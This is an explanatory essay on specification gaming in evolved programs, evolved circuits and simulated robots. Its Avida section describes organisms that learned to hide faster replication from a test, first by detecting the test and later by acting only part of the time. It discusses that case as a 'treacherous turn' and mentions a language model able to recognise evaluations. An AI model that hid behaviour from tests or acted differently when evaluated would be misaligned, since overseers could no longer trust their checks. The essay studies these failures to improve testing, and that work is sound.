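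The date is also uncertain. Lehman and colleagues cite the research on high mutation rates, which Muehlhauser's *Treacherous turns in the wild* (2021) identifies as the study published in 2001. Discover, writing in 2005, says the experiment happened "not long ago" and gives a simpler motive: Ofria wanted to see what would happen if he stopped the organisms from adapting. Both accounts ultimately come from Ofria. The later one is more detailed and gives a scientific reason for the test, but it appeared 13 years after the magazine article. They agree that the organisms kept getting faster, that Ofria took some time to work out why, and that the test inputs were the cause.

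### Random inputs and part-time tasks

Ofria first tried to fix this by drawing the test inputs at random from the same distribution as the inputs in the main population, so the organisms no longer had a fixed set of numbers to respond to. This helped, but replication rates still rose.

The organisms now skipped the tasks that sped up their replication some of the time and performed them the rest. A program can do this without generating any randomness. For example, it could perform a task only when the first number it receives is even. If that number is even half the time, the program would perform the task half the time, both in the test and in the population.

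Suppose an organism performs a task with probability q each time it runs, and that the test catches it only if it performs the task there. It passes with probability 1 − q and later benefits with probability q. The probability that it does both is

q(1 − q)

An organism that always performs the task never passes the test, while one that never performs it passes but gains nothing. The probability of both passing the test and later gaining from the task is highest at q = 0.5, where it is 25 percent, and falls to 9 percent at q = 0.1 or q = 0.9. Lehman and colleagues also use the example of a task performed half the time.

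This covers a single test. The system tested only mutants, so exact copies of an organism that had passed would have entered the population untested, but any descendant with a new mutation would have faced the test again. If a line of descent goes through n independent tests, the probability of passing them all and then benefiting is q(1 − q)^n, which peaks at q = 1/(n + 1). With three tests, the best value of q is one quarter. Frequent mutations mean frequent tests, so Ofria's experiment may have favoured organisms that performed the tasks quite rarely.

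Testing each mutant several times would have made the test harder to pass but probably would not have solved the problem. An organism that performs a task half the time has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten tests, but one that performs it one time in 20 has about a 60 percent chance. If the task doubles an organism's speed, the second organism still replicates about 5 percent faster than its rivals on average, which is a large advantage over hundreds of generations.

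Ofria eventually solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage, meaning an organism and its ancestors. As organisms lived in the population, the system eliminated in real time any that would otherwise have out-replicated their ancestors.

This closed the loophole because replication speed was now measured in the environment where replicating faster was an advantage. An organism could slow down to avoid elimination, but then it would be replicating no faster than its ancestors, which was all Ofria had wanted. Avida also made this tracking practical. Richard Lenski, a biologist who worked with Ofria, told Discover that Avida automatically recorded every mutation in every organism.

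The magazine doesn't mention the random inputs or the final fix. It quotes Ofria as saying that he has full knowledge of Avida and can control anything in it, "except I can't get them to stop adapting". That is hard to reconcile with his having found a fix in time for a study published in 2001. He may have been exaggerating for a journalist, or the experiment may have taken place later than Muehlhauser believes.

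### A treacherous turn

Muehlhauser, a researcher and writer on AI risk, sees the case as a "treacherous turn". The philosopher Nick Bostrom used this term in 2014 for an AI that behaves well in a controlled environment so that people will release it, then pursues its own goals once they can no longer stop it. Some people had told Muehlhauser that this was unrealistic even for a machine far more capable than any that existed, and he replied that it had already happened in Avida.

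His own definition is narrower than Bostrom's scenario. It requires a system to learn to detect a test, hide its undesired properties during the test, and show them at other times. The organisms in the first round meet this definition fairly well, but those in the second round do not, because they could not tell the test from ordinary life and behaved the same way in both. They passed because a single test often misses behavior that occurs only some of the time.

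Muehlhauser quotes the full story, but his summary leaves out the first signal, the rising replication rates, and goes straight from the organisms' behaviour to "Once he discovered this". The entry in the public list uses the same phrase and probably came from this summary, which would explain why it also omits the rising rates.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thought people could learn little about the danger from this example. Shah accepted that the behaviour could be called deception, since the organisms lowered their replication rates in a way that gave the supervisor a false belief. But it did not seem reasonable to Shah to describe the organisms as "trying" to do anything. They had acquired the behaviour through trial and error, and Shah presumed that an AI would not cause a catastrophe that way. If it did, it would first have made failed attempts, which should be a very clear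 warning.

Xu (2021), in *[Linkpost] Treacherous turns in the wild*, shared the example on the forum LessWrong, where Zac Hatfield-Dodds similarly objected that a treacherous turn implies planning and some model of the humans involved, and the organisms had neither. He called their behaviour a "nearest unblocked strategy", meaning that when someone blocks one way of reaching a result, the search settles on the closest way that remains open. The term fits both rounds well. When Ofria blocked faster replication in the test, evolution produced organisms that replicated faster everywhere else. When he then removed the fixed inputs, it produced organisms that replicated faster part of the time.

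Shah and Hatfield-Dodds are right that the organisms had no intentions, but Muehlhauser's definition does not mention intentions. The case is good evidence for the more limited claim that if a test removes everything that shows a certain property, and that property is useful elsewhere, selection will favour whatever has the property without showing it in the test. This requires no planning, and it is much less clear how much the case shows about a system that can plan, since such a system might hide something successfully on its first attempt.

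Neel Nanda, replying to Hatfield-Dodds, argued that toy results like this are the kind of warning to expect before a more serious case. Some current language models also show signs of recognising tests. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model appears largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use in its internal representations, though this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far.

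Shah's point about failed attempts assumes that people would treat them as a warning. Ofria's system must have produced plenty of them, because every faster mutant it deleted had failed to get past the test. He had no reason to be alarmed, since the test was meant to delete those mutants and each deletion looked like evidence that it was working. Hatfield-Dodds drew the lesson from safety engineering that people need to learn from near misses. Suppressing and ignoring the failures only adds selection pressure towards whatever the test cannot detect.

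## Evolved circuits that depended on their laboratory

Ofria's organisms adapted to inputs that he had not realised were the same in every test. Many conditions in a laboratory also stay roughly the same from one test to the next, such as the temperature, the power supply and the equipment on the bench. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Sussex evolved electronic circuits by testing every candidate as a real circuit. This avoided the simulator errors that can make a controller that works in simulation fail on a robot, but the circuits could come to depend on any physical condition in the room.

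### A chip with no clock

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* describes the best-known of these experiments, which Thompson presented in 1996. He used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by writing to its memory. The chip has a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each linked to its four neighbours. The memory determines which signals a cell takes in, which logical operation (such as AND or OR) it performs on them, and what it passes on in each direction. Thompson used a 10 by 10 corner of the grid. Each cell needed 18 bits, so a string of 1,800 bits, the genotype, described a whole circuit.

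The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz square wave from a 10 kHz one. A square wave is a voltage that jumps back and forth between two levels. Ideally, the circuit would output a steady 5 volts for one wave and 0 volts for the other.

An engineer would normally time the wave with a clock, or with a capacitor and a resistor, but Thompson provided neither, and many people thought the task was impossible. Each cell passes on a signal in less than 5 nanoseconds, so a chain of all 100 would delay it by less than half a microsecond. A cycle lasts about 100 microseconds for the faster tone and about 1,000 for the slower one.

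The evolutionary algorithm started with 50 random genotypes. In each generation, it kept the best one unchanged and bred 49 others, favouring parents with higher ranks and changing an average of 2.7 bits in each offspring. To test a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip and played ten half-second tones, five of each frequency, in random order. A measuring device called an integrator added up the output voltage over each tone. The fitness was

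F = c |k₁A − k₂B|

where A is the total of the five readings for the 1 kHz tones, B is the total for the 10 kHz tones, and c only sets the scale. In effect, F measures the gap between the average output voltages for the two tones. If the input spends half its time at 0 volts and half at 5, four simple circuits compare as follows.

| Circuit | Average at 1 kHz | Average at 10 kHz | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
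| Output always high | 5 V | 5 V | 0 V |
| Copies the input | 2.5 V | 2.5 V | 0 V |
| High only for 10 kHz | 0 V | 5 V | 5 V |
| High only for 1 kHz | 5 V | 0 V | 5 V |

The constants k₁ and k₂, which differ by less than 1 percent, correct for the integrator's slightly different responses to the two square waves. With both constants set to 1, a circuit that simply copied its input got a small score from this measurement error, and evolution could not get past such circuits. Thompson adjusted the constants so that copying scored zero. Copying was arguably the project's clearest case of specification gaming, although he doesn't describe how he noticed the problem.

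### An output that looked perfect

Thompson kept an oscilloscope, which plots voltage against time on a screen, connected to the chip's output throughout the experiment. Photographs of the screen show how the best circuit improved.

In the first generation, the best circuit produced a constant 5 volts. By generation 220, the best one roughly copied its input. By generation 1,400, the output was mostly high for one tone and mostly low for the other, with very odd waveforms. Thompson writes that the waveforms at generation 2,550 "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". Digital circuits are supposed to switch their transistors fully on or off, but these circuits also used the voltages in between.

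The oddities then disappeared. The output looked perfect in the photograph from generation 3,500, though occasional spikes continued until about generation 4,100. At generation 5,000, the output switched cleanly between 0 and 5 volts whenever the tone changed. The finished circuit's output alone gave no reason to suspect anything unusual inside.

Thompson had deliberately let evolution use the chip's physics in any way that raised the score, and he expected that the results might suit one piece of silicon too closely. For these reasons, and not because a strange result had alarmed him, he tested whether the circuit depended on its surroundings and found that it did.

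### Cells that mattered without a connection

Thompson first traced every path through the circuit that could lead to the output. About half the cells had no such path, so in theory they could not affect the result.

He then checked which cells the circuit needed. A program picked a cell at random, clamped its output to a constant 0 or 1, and measured the circuit's fitness again. If performance had dropped, the program released the cell. Otherwise, it left the clamp in place. Repeating this many times built up a large set of cells that the circuit could do without.

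The method could miss very small effects. Suppose, for example, that random variation between tests hides any drop in fitness smaller than 0.1 percent. If clamping each of ten cells lowers fitness by 0.05 percent, clamping all ten would lower it by about half a percent, yet each clamp would seem harmless. The problem arose with some of the cells in the top-left corner. Thompson dealt with them by hand, watching the oscilloscope for several minutes after adding a clamp to check for occasional spikes.

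The circuit needed only 32 cells, and a few of these had no path to the output. Clamping the unconnected cells in the top-left corner caused stray pulses, or a short delay when the tone changed. Clamping one at the bottom right severely disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggested that these cells might influence their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which.

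The circuit's timing was even harder to explain. Its cells settle into a fixed state soon after the input goes high and stay that way until the input drops. Yet the output is correct within 200 nanoseconds of the drop, so something in the chip must have retained a trace of how long the input was high. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) suggested parasitic capacitance, the unintended ability of wires and transistors to store a little charge. Nobody has confirmed this, so Thompson's circuit is still not fully explained.

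### A light bulb and some open windows

During evolution, the temperature of the chip's case stayed within 5 degrees of 31.2°C. Thompson heated it to 43.0°C by putting a 60-watt light bulb nearby, and cooled it to 23.5°C by opening all the laboratory windows on a cool, breezy evening.

Both changes caused errors a small fraction of the time. On the hot chip, the output for the 10 kHz tone dropped to 0 volts when it should have stayed at 5. On the cold chip, the output for the 1 kHz tone jumped to 5 volts.

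At its usual temperature, the circuit gave a steady 5 volts for any frequency above 4.5 kHz, a steady 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, and a mixture in between. When the chip was heated or cooled, the circuit could still tell tones apart, but the mixed range shifted until it reached one of the two test tones. This makes sense because the circuit had no clock and could measure time only by how quickly its components responded, which varies with temperature.

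To test whether the circuit depended on one patch of silicon, Thompson loaded the final population into a different 10-by-10 region of the same chip. The individual that had been best lost about 7 percent of its fitness. If its output was always either fully high or fully low, this loss means it was wrong about 3.5 percent of the time.

Another individual in the population scored within 0.1 percent of perfect in the new region, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. When Thompson moved this new population back, its best individual also got worse, but another worked perfectly in the old region. The population contained many slight variations on the same design, and some happened to suit the other region.

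Many retellings make the circuit sound more fragile than it was. Thompson reports that it worked perfectly over the 10-degree range to which the population had been exposed, but Lehman and colleagues write that it worked "only in the specific temperature conditions in the lab". Thompson also found that one unconnected cell had a severe effect and others had small ones, whereas Damn Interesting's *On the Origin of Circuits* (2007) says that disabling any one of five unconnected cells made the chip unable to tell the tones apart.

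Layzell, a colleague of Thompson's at Sussex, overstated how much the circuit depended on its chip. *The 'Evolvable Motherboard'* (Layzell, 1998) says that the circuit "failed to work" on another chip or another area of the same chip. Thompson's original paper reports a 7 percent loss in another area of the same chip and no test on another chip. When Thompson later tried another chip, the circuit performed worse, so it did depend on the particular chip, but the claim that it worked only on one chip is too strong.

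Thompson's circuit is not a good example of specification gaming, because its task was to distinguish two tones on the chip where it evolved, and it did. Lehman and colleagues also place it among legitimate solutions that exceeded expectations. The task did not include tolerating heat and cold, and Thompson writes that "no more could reasonably be expected of it". A manufacturer could still reasonably complain about the circuit's temperature tolerance, since Layzell notes that most commercial chips tolerate changes of about 60 degrees in either direction.

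He proposed adding the missing requirements to the test by evaluating each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and with a range of supply voltages. A circuit that relied on the quirks of one chip would then score badly on the others. He later evolved the circuit further on five chips under varied conditions, which made it more robust.

### A gate that needed the oscilloscope

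Paul Layzell wanted a system that was easier to inspect than Thompson's chip, so he built a board with about 1,500 electronic switches that could connect plug-in components in a huge number of ways. He could attach instruments almost anywhere on the board. One of his first tasks was to evolve a NOT gate, which gives a high output for a low input and a low output for a high one.

He applied 50 low inputs and 50 high ones in random order, and measured the output five times for each. The fitness was

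F = (L − H) / 5

where L is the sum of all the output readings for low inputs, in millivolts, and H is the sum for high inputs. The supply was 2.8 volts, so a perfect gate would score 50 × 2,800 = 140,000. A gate with a constant output would score zero.

For about 2,000 generations, no circuit worked reliably. Then a weak gate appeared, and within about 50 generations its descendants scored around 133,000. The output was nearly perfect on the oscilloscope, but the circuit diagram made no sense because the gate had no connection to the board's 0-volt line, which a working gate needs so that current can flow.

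The missing path ran through the oscilloscope. Its input behaves like a 10-million-ohm resistor, which lets through about 0.3 millionths of an amp at 2.8 volts, enough for the gate to work. When Layzell unplugged the oscilloscope, the gate stopped working. Bird and Layzell also report that a simulated version worked when they represented the oscilloscope as a resistor, which confirmed the explanation.

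Layzell does not record whether he first noticed the missing connection or the effect of unplugging the oscilloscope. He could not have found the problem by watching the output on the oscilloscope, because the gate worked properly whenever the oscilloscope was connected.

The circuit scored almost the same when Layzell swapped in other boards of the same components, so it did not depend on the particular transistors with which it had evolved. Thompson had tested his circuit by moving it to different silicon, and someone who ran only that test on this one could have concluded that it was robust.

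This is a harmless example of specification gaming. The gate passed every test, but it worked only with the oscilloscope connected, and someone who wants a NOT gate wants one that works without it. The fault was in the test set-up rather than the fitness formula, since a formula that rewards correct output can't show where the current goes.

### Oscillators that were radios

Bird and Layzell's paper describes an experiment that went wrong on the same board. Layzell was trying to evolve a 25 kHz oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal by itself. He used ten transistors and no capacitors, although engineers normally use a capacitor to set the timing.

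A network of transistors is very unlikely to oscillate by chance. When Layzell rewarded only the frequency and size of an oscillation, evolution had nothing to build on. He therefore also rewarded the amplitude, or strength, of the output, even if it was only noise. His fitness function was

F = a + k (f_min / f_max)(f_target − |f_target − f|)

for frequencies above 60 Hz, and just F = a for anything lower. Here a is the average amplitude and f is the average frequency over 20 samples, taken 100 microseconds apart. The ratio of the lowest sampled frequency to the highest, f_min / f_max, rewards a steady frequency, and k is a scaling constant.

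Suppose k is chosen so that a steady 25 kHz signal gets 3 points for frequency, added to its amplitude. A steady 20 kHz signal then gets 2.4 points for frequency. If the frequency varies between 20 and 30 kHz during the samples and averages 25 kHz, the ratio is two thirds and the signal gets 2. Noise too slow or too weak to register as a frequency still gets points for its amplitude, so a circuit that amplifies it more scores higher.

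Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators within 1 percent of the target frequency. Some circuits from other runs also had high fitness, but an oscilloscope showed that they did not oscillate stably, which was apparently the first sign that something was wrong. Their signals were weak, between 10 and 50 millivolts, and the frequency fluctuated rapidly.

The circuits seem to have been amplifying radio waves from PCs in the laboratory. The samples covered only about 2 milliseconds, and the radio signals were steady enough in that time to score well. For example, a signal that drifts from 20 to 30 kHz over 50 milliseconds changes by only 400 Hz in 2 milliseconds. Around 25 kHz, the ratio of its lowest to highest frequency would be about 0.98, so the drift would barely lower its score. An oscilloscope shows the output for long enough to make the drift visible.

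A radio needs an aerial and an input that responds to very faint signals. The board's printed metal tracks served as the aerial. They led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 million ohms, so even a tiny charge could affect the circuit. Bird and Layzell confirmed this sensitivity by testing how the circuits responded to a nearby hand. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose as the hand approached, stayed high while it remained there, and fell if the person was earthed.

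The hand test shows that the circuits responded to electrical disturbances in the air, but not that the signals came from PCs. Bird and Layzell do not describe switching off the PCs to see whether the signals stopped. The PCs are a likely source, because they were close to the circuits and PCs emit radio waves over a wide range of frequencies.

Layzell had set the 60 Hz limit so that the equipment would not mistake the 50 Hz hum of the British mains supply for an oscillation, but this limit could not exclude radio signals near the target frequency. To exclude them, he would have had to test the circuits inside a shielded box or check that each one kept oscillating when its surroundings changed.

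The evolved radio is a much clearer case of specification gaming than Thompson's circuit. Layzell wanted oscillators, which generate a signal, but these circuits picked up one that already existed. Bird and Layzell nevertheless valued the result because the circuits had evolved to use radio waves without anyone specifying them as an input. That would interest someone studying how new senses evolve. They compare the radio to an "ear" that Gordon Pask demonstrated in 1958, in which metal threads grew in a chemical solution until the device could distinguish two tones.

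### The soldering iron

Some of the circuits that really oscillated were sensitive to other equipment. Despite high-quality power supplies and extensive filtering, they stopped working when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

These oscillators did not need the soldering iron. When the researchers loaded the same circuit onto the board again, it worked whether the iron was on or off. Disconnecting the iron had apparently sent a brief disturbance through the power supply that stopped an oscillation already running.

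Further tests showed that the circuit also failed to start if the computer set the board's switches in a different order. Bird and Layzell infer that it depended on some initial condition, such as a charge left in the right place by the original sequence. A drawing of the finished circuit would not show that condition, because the switches end up in the same positions either way.

These oscillators were fragile, but they generated their own signal, so they are not specification gaming in the way the radio is. The soldering iron's effect is also a rare example of an accidental discovery. A researcher might think of changing the temperature or replacing the transistors, but would be unlikely to plan a test that involved unplugging a tool on another bench.

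### Oscillators that fooled the counter

Another group evolved oscillators on reconfigurable chips. *Evolving oscillators in silico* (1999) reports circuits that satisfied the fitness goal through a different loophole, aliasing, in which a fast signal looks like a slower one because the equipment samples it too rarely. For example, if a computer reads the voltage 10,000 times a second, an 11 kHz wave gives the same readings as a 1 kHz wave, because the faster wave completes 1.1 cycles between readings and the computer cannot detect the extra whole cycle. Layzell had guarded against this by using a separate device to convert the frequency to a voltage, which the computer then sampled.

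More recent work shows that a circuit can produce the right number of pulses without oscillating regularly. Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, counted how many times the output rose past 2 volts in one second. Their fitness function was

F = 1 / |f − n|

where f is the target number of pulses and n is the number counted. A circuit that misses by four pulses scores 0.25, and one that misses by a single pulse scores 1. The formula takes no account of when the pulses arrive, so a thousand pulses at random moments score as well as a thousand evenly spaced ones.

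The best circuit reached the maximum fitness, but the oscilloscope showed a high voltage that dipped at irregular intervals. When Whitley and colleagues measured it repeatedly, the frequency was sometimes as much as 100 Hz above or below the target. They suggest one second may have been too short to enforce a steady rhythm.

Luck may also have contributed. Suppose a circuit's count is equally likely to be any whole number within 100 of the target. The count then has a 1.5 percent chance of being within one pulse of the target, but in a population of 50 such circuits, the chance that at least one gets that close is about 53 percent. The algorithm would then give a top score to a circuit that was no steadier than the rest.

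Whitley and colleagues also loaded this circuit onto three other chips of the same model. Two gave no measurable output, and the third produced a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz. Heating the original chip to 62°C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output fell to zero, and the circuit recovered when the chip cooled. This circuit was much more fragile than Thompson's tone circuit. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) reports that researchers evolved the tone circuit again on a modern chip.

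## Robots that failed outside the simulator

Thompson and Layzell could evolve their circuits on real hardware, but most people who train robots cannot, because a real robot is slow, breaks easily and cannot be run as a thousand copies at once. Instead, they train a controller in simulation and then load it onto the robot, where it often performs worse. This difference in performance is called the reality gap.

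Moving to the robot can also expose specification gaming, because the robot does not share the simulator's errors.

### Too little noise and too much

In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how the gap between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in reality depends on the random noise that the simulator adds to sensors and motors. They worked at Sussex with the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, and built their simulator from measurements of a real Khepera. They then evolved small neural networks for two tasks. In one, the robot had to cover as much ground as possible without hitting four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to drive towards a desk lamp.

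They used three noise levels: none, the amount measured on the real robot, and twice that amount. They ran evolution five times for each task at each level, for 30 runs in total. They then loaded the evolved networks onto the Khepera and scored each one out of 10 for how closely the robot's behaviour matched the simulation. The average scores were as follows.

| Noise in the simulator | Avoiding obstacles | Seeking light |
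|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Behaviour on the robot matched the simulation best when the simulated noise was realistic. The figures are rough, because the researchers judged the match themselves and each average covers only five runs. Every controller Jakobi and colleagues saw on the robot bore at least some resemblance to its simulated behaviour. Two failures are better evidence than the averages, because the researchers could explain them.

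One controller, evolved in a simulator without noise, avoided obstacles by always turning exactly 90 degrees, so it circled the arena repeatedly and scored well. A real Khepera robot never turns exactly the same way twice. If each turn is off by about 3 degrees in a random direction, the robot's heading is typically off by about 12 degrees after 16 turns. The real robot drifted off its circuit, and because its network ignored the sensors on one side, it hit obstacles.

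The other controller, evolved with double noise, sought the light almost perfectly in simulation but got 2 out of 10 for its match with reality, the lowest of the 30 marks. It used one light sensor on each side, and each sensor drove the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp, both sensors were lit too weakly to drive the wheels together. In simulation, the extra noise occasionally raised both readings and the robot moved forward. This hardly ever happened on the real robot, so it jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall.

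Researchers could find these failures without suspecting them first, because the purpose of the experiment was to run the controllers on the robot. The second failure is more surprising because the controller relied on noise, which is commonly added to stop controllers from relying on details of a simulator.

### Making the gap part of the search

In *The Transferability Approach* (2013), Sylvain Koos, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Stéphane Doncieux argued that the controllers with the highest simulated scores often exploit badly modelled physics, so searching harder for a high score would widen the reality gap. They therefore gave the evolutionary algorithm two objectives, which were to maximize the usual fitness in simulation and to minimize the disparity between a controller's behaviour in simulation and on the robot.

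Suppose the disparity is simply the difference in distance walked, and three gaits perform as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Gait | Simulation | Robot | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.5 m | 0.3 m | 1.2 m |
| B | 1.0 m | 0.9 m | 0.1 m |
| C | 0.8 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 m |

A search for simulated distance alone would select A, the worst of the three gaits on the floor. When the search also minimizes disparity, the algorithm keeps every gait that no other gait beats on both objectives. It keeps A and B but discards C, because B walks further than C in simulation and has a smaller disparity. The researcher can then pick B.

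Measuring the disparity takes a trial on the robot, but evolution tests thousands of controllers. Koos and his co-authors therefore ran only a few on the robot and estimated the disparity of the others from their similarity to those few. About ten physical trials were enough to find good controllers for a small wheeled robot and for a four-legged walker.

The disparity between simulation and reality does not show why a gait fails. The method steers away from exploits and ordinary modelling errors in the same way, without anyone having to identify either.

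### Agents that slid along walls

Savva, Kadian and colleagues (2019), in *Habitat*, introduced a fast simulator of building interiors for training virtual robots. Its main task was to reach a given point in an unfamiliar building without a map. The usual score is SPL, or success weighted by path length:

SPL = S × l / max(l, p)

where S is 1 if the agent stops close enough to the goal and 0 if not, l is the length of the shortest route, and p is the length of the agent's route. An agent that reaches the goal but walks 10 metres when 8 would have done scores 0.8.

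In November 2019, *DD-PPO*, by a group that included Kadian and Savva, reported an agent with a nearly perfect average SPL of 0.948 in test buildings. It described the task as "solved", in quotation marks, for agents with a depth camera and perfect knowledge of their position. The researchers were surprised enough to investigate. They guessed that the agent had learned how buildings are usually laid out, and tested this by training a blind agent that knew only its position and heading. On routes of 20 to 25 metres, the blind agent scored about 0.3 and the one with a camera scored 0.95, so the camera mattered. The experiment was a sensible check, but it did not test what happened when an agent hit a wall.

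In Habitat, an agent that drove into a wall slid along it. If a forward step of 25 centimetres would have ended inside an obstacle, the simulator moved the agent to a free point near the intended one. It then counted the straight line between the old and new positions as the distance travelled, even if that line passed through the obstacle. If the shortest route is 5 metres and an agent wastes half a metre, its SPL is 5/5.5, or 0.91. If it also saves half a metre by cutting corners, its SPL is 1.

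In *Are We Making Real Progress in Simulated Environments?* (December 2019), Kadian, Truong and colleagues compared the Habitat simulator with a real robot. They put cardboard obstacles in a room of 6.5 by 10 metres, scanned it in three arrangements, and loaded the scans into the simulator. In each arrangement, nine agents made each of five trips three times, both in simulation and on a wheeled robot called LoCoBot. This gave 405 runs in simulation and 405 on the robot. The robot runs took 40.5 hours.

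For each agent i, this gives a score in simulation, s_i, and a score on the robot, r_i. Kadian and colleagues measured how well one predicts the other with the ordinary Pearson correlation:

SRCC = Σ(s_i − s̄)(r_i − r̄) / √(Σ(s_i − s̄)² × Σ(r_i − r̄)²)

where s̄ and r̄ are the averages over the nine agents. A value of 1 means that the points lie on a rising straight line, so that a better agent in simulation is also better on the robot. A value near 0 means that the simulated score is no guide. It says nothing about whether the agents do well, and a simulator that overstated every score by the same amount could still get 1.

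With the settings of the 2019 Habitat competition, the correlation between results in simulation and on the robot was 0.18 for success rate and 0.603 for SPL. All but one of the agents succeeded nearly every time in simulation, but their success on the robot varied widely. When sliding was switched off, so that agents stopped at walls as the robot did, the correlations rose to 0.844 and 0.875. Kadian and colleagues attribute this to tuning two settings, sliding and simulated motor noise, but the best noise level was zero, which the competition had already used, so the whole improvement came from switching off sliding.

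The published SPL averages for the nine agents give correlations of 0.61 and 0.87, which match the reported figures after rounding. The list omits success rates, so the rise in their correlation from 0.18 to 0.844 is harder to check. That rise probably overstates the improvement somewhat, because the team tried 22 combinations of settings and reported the best one on the same nine agents. With so few agents, the usual 95 percent confidence interval around 0.18 also runs from about −0.55 to 0.75.

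### What the team knew before the robot runs

Savva and colleagues, who built Habitat, knew that agents could slide. In April 2019 they described sliding as part of "a more realistic collision model" than those of earlier simulators, some of which moved agents in jumps between fixed points. They presented it as a complication for the agent, because a step forward might not take it to the expected position.

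It is less clear when anyone noticed that agents were exploiting sliding. Kadian and colleagues write that they found the problem on "deeper investigation" of the low correlation, which implies that the robot runs came first. Their list of agents doesn't quite fit that order. The correlation of 0.18 was calculated from all nine agents, six of which had trained with sliding off. Somebody had therefore thought sliding worth switching off before those six were trained, and so before the full set of robot runs that supposedly exposed the problem.

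The most likely explanation is that early trials on the robot went badly, the team worked out why, and then trained more agents for the full comparison. Training each agent would have taken about 13 hours at the speed reported in *DD-PPO*, so adding more would have been easy. But the paper mentions only that the discovery came "during experimentation", and the first sign could have been a robot stuck against a wall, a low number or a replay in the simulator.

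The organisers of the next competition switched sliding off (AI Habitat, *Habitat Challenge 2020*, 2020), and the winning SPL fell to 0.21. Sliding may account for very little of that fall, because the organisers also removed the sensor that told agents exactly where they were, and *DD-PPO* had already reported an SPL of only 0.15 without that sensor.

*What does really matter in image goal navigation?* (2025) reports that sliding is still the default in the simulator. It examines several public code repositories and identifies one, FGPrompt, that had apparently never changed the setting. Installing and running FGPrompt confirmed that its agents were both trained and tested with sliding on.

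### An error that the policy never sought

A policy can fail to transfer to a real robot because training led it to rely on a simulator error that raised its score. It can also fail because the simulator was wrong about something the policy would have met anyway, such as the grip of the floor. Only the first case is an exploit, but either can produce a low correlation between simulated and real performance.

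Turning sliding off without changing the agents showed that sliding caused most of the mismatch, but not that the agents had learned to use it. Testing that requires comparing agents trained with sliding to agents trained without it. The averages published by Kadian and colleagues allow a rough version of this comparison.

| Training | Agents | SPL, sliding on | SPL, sliding off | SPL on the robot |
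|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sliding | 3 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Without sliding | 6 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Agents trained with sliding lost 0.20 when it was removed, as one would expect if they had learned to cheat. But agents trained without sliding lost 0.13. They cannot have learned to exploit it, so they must have benefited because sliding made their collisions less harmful. Perhaps two thirds of the inflation was therefore an ordinary modelling error. The paper's statement that cheating policies "fail disastrously" on a robot also looks too strong, since the three agents trained with sliding did slightly better on the robot than the other six. Those three also trained without motor noise, however, so the difference may not be due to sliding. Counting how often each kind of agent drove into walls would be a better test.

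Real and simulated results can differ even when a robot's policy never trained in a simulator and so could not have learned to exploit its loopholes. *What do we learn from a large-scale study of pre-trained visual representations* (2023) compared scores on a simulated benchmark with the results of real robots that had learned from demonstrations on real hardware. The correlation was −0.475, but it rose to 0.895 when the researchers rebuilt the simulation to resemble the real set-up more closely.

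A simulator error can also lower a score. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot policy that put a can in a basket and let go. The can then shot out at 22 metres per second, and the benchmark recorded a failure. The physics engine had wrongly calculated that the can overlapped the basket's thin wall, typically by about 2 centimetres, and had pushed it out in a single step of 4 milliseconds. A video shows the can flying but not the cause, because the fault occurs between two frames.

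The tool SimuGuard checks every physics step for ejections, in which an object starts moving faster than gravity or the robot's touch can explain. It then replays the episode with identical motor commands and one physics setting changed. On the basket task, 21 of the policy's 23 failures contained an ejection, and 18 of the 23 became successes when the replay limited how fast the engine could push objects apart. The benchmark's own scripted demonstration also had ejections in 16 of its 22 failures. Because the script was fixed and involved no learning, this is strong evidence that the ejections come from an ordinary simulator error rather than an exploit the policy learned.

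### Catching exploits before the robot fails

In two other studies from 2026, policies probably did learn to exploit the simulator's errors. In *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026), a policy for a robotic fish learned to command a very rapid flutter. The simulator's water model did not account for earlier motion and treated a small, fast flutter the same as a large, slow stroke. For example, a fin that swings 3 degrees either way ten times a second reaches the same top speed as one that swings 30 degrees either way once a second. If the simulated force depends only on speed, both produce the same peak thrust.

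A plot of the motor's commanded angle against its measured angle exposed the problem, because the real motor could not follow the flutter. This check needs only one short run and no judgement about how a fish should swim. The paper suggests that a policy will exploit whatever its simulator cannot distinguish, but states that its experiments do not prove this. Running the unrestricted policy and a restricted one on the same hardware would be the decisive test.

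*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) examines simulators that are neural networks trained on recordings of a four-legged robot called ANYmal D. The rebuilt simulators passed the usual check by accurately predicting new recordings. Policies trained inside them fell in at most 0.2 percent of 512 episodes there, but the same policies fell in all 80 episodes under simulated physics. The 10,000 rows of training data contained no falls, so the networks had no examples of falling to learn from.

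Running a policy in a second simulator is much cheaper than risking a robot, and it works as long as the two simulators don't share the same fault. A failure in the second simulator shows that the policy depends on the first, but not that training steered it towards the fault. To look for evidence of steering, the study measured how far each policy strayed from the recorded data. The policies that fell had strayed 6.6 to 7.9 times as far as an existing policy built by the robot model's original developers. However, some of that distance came from the speeds the researchers commanded during training. Only about 13 percent of those speeds were close to any speed in the recordings, so a policy that simply followed the commands would also have ended up far from the data.

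## The robot hand that only appeared to grasp, and images with hidden data

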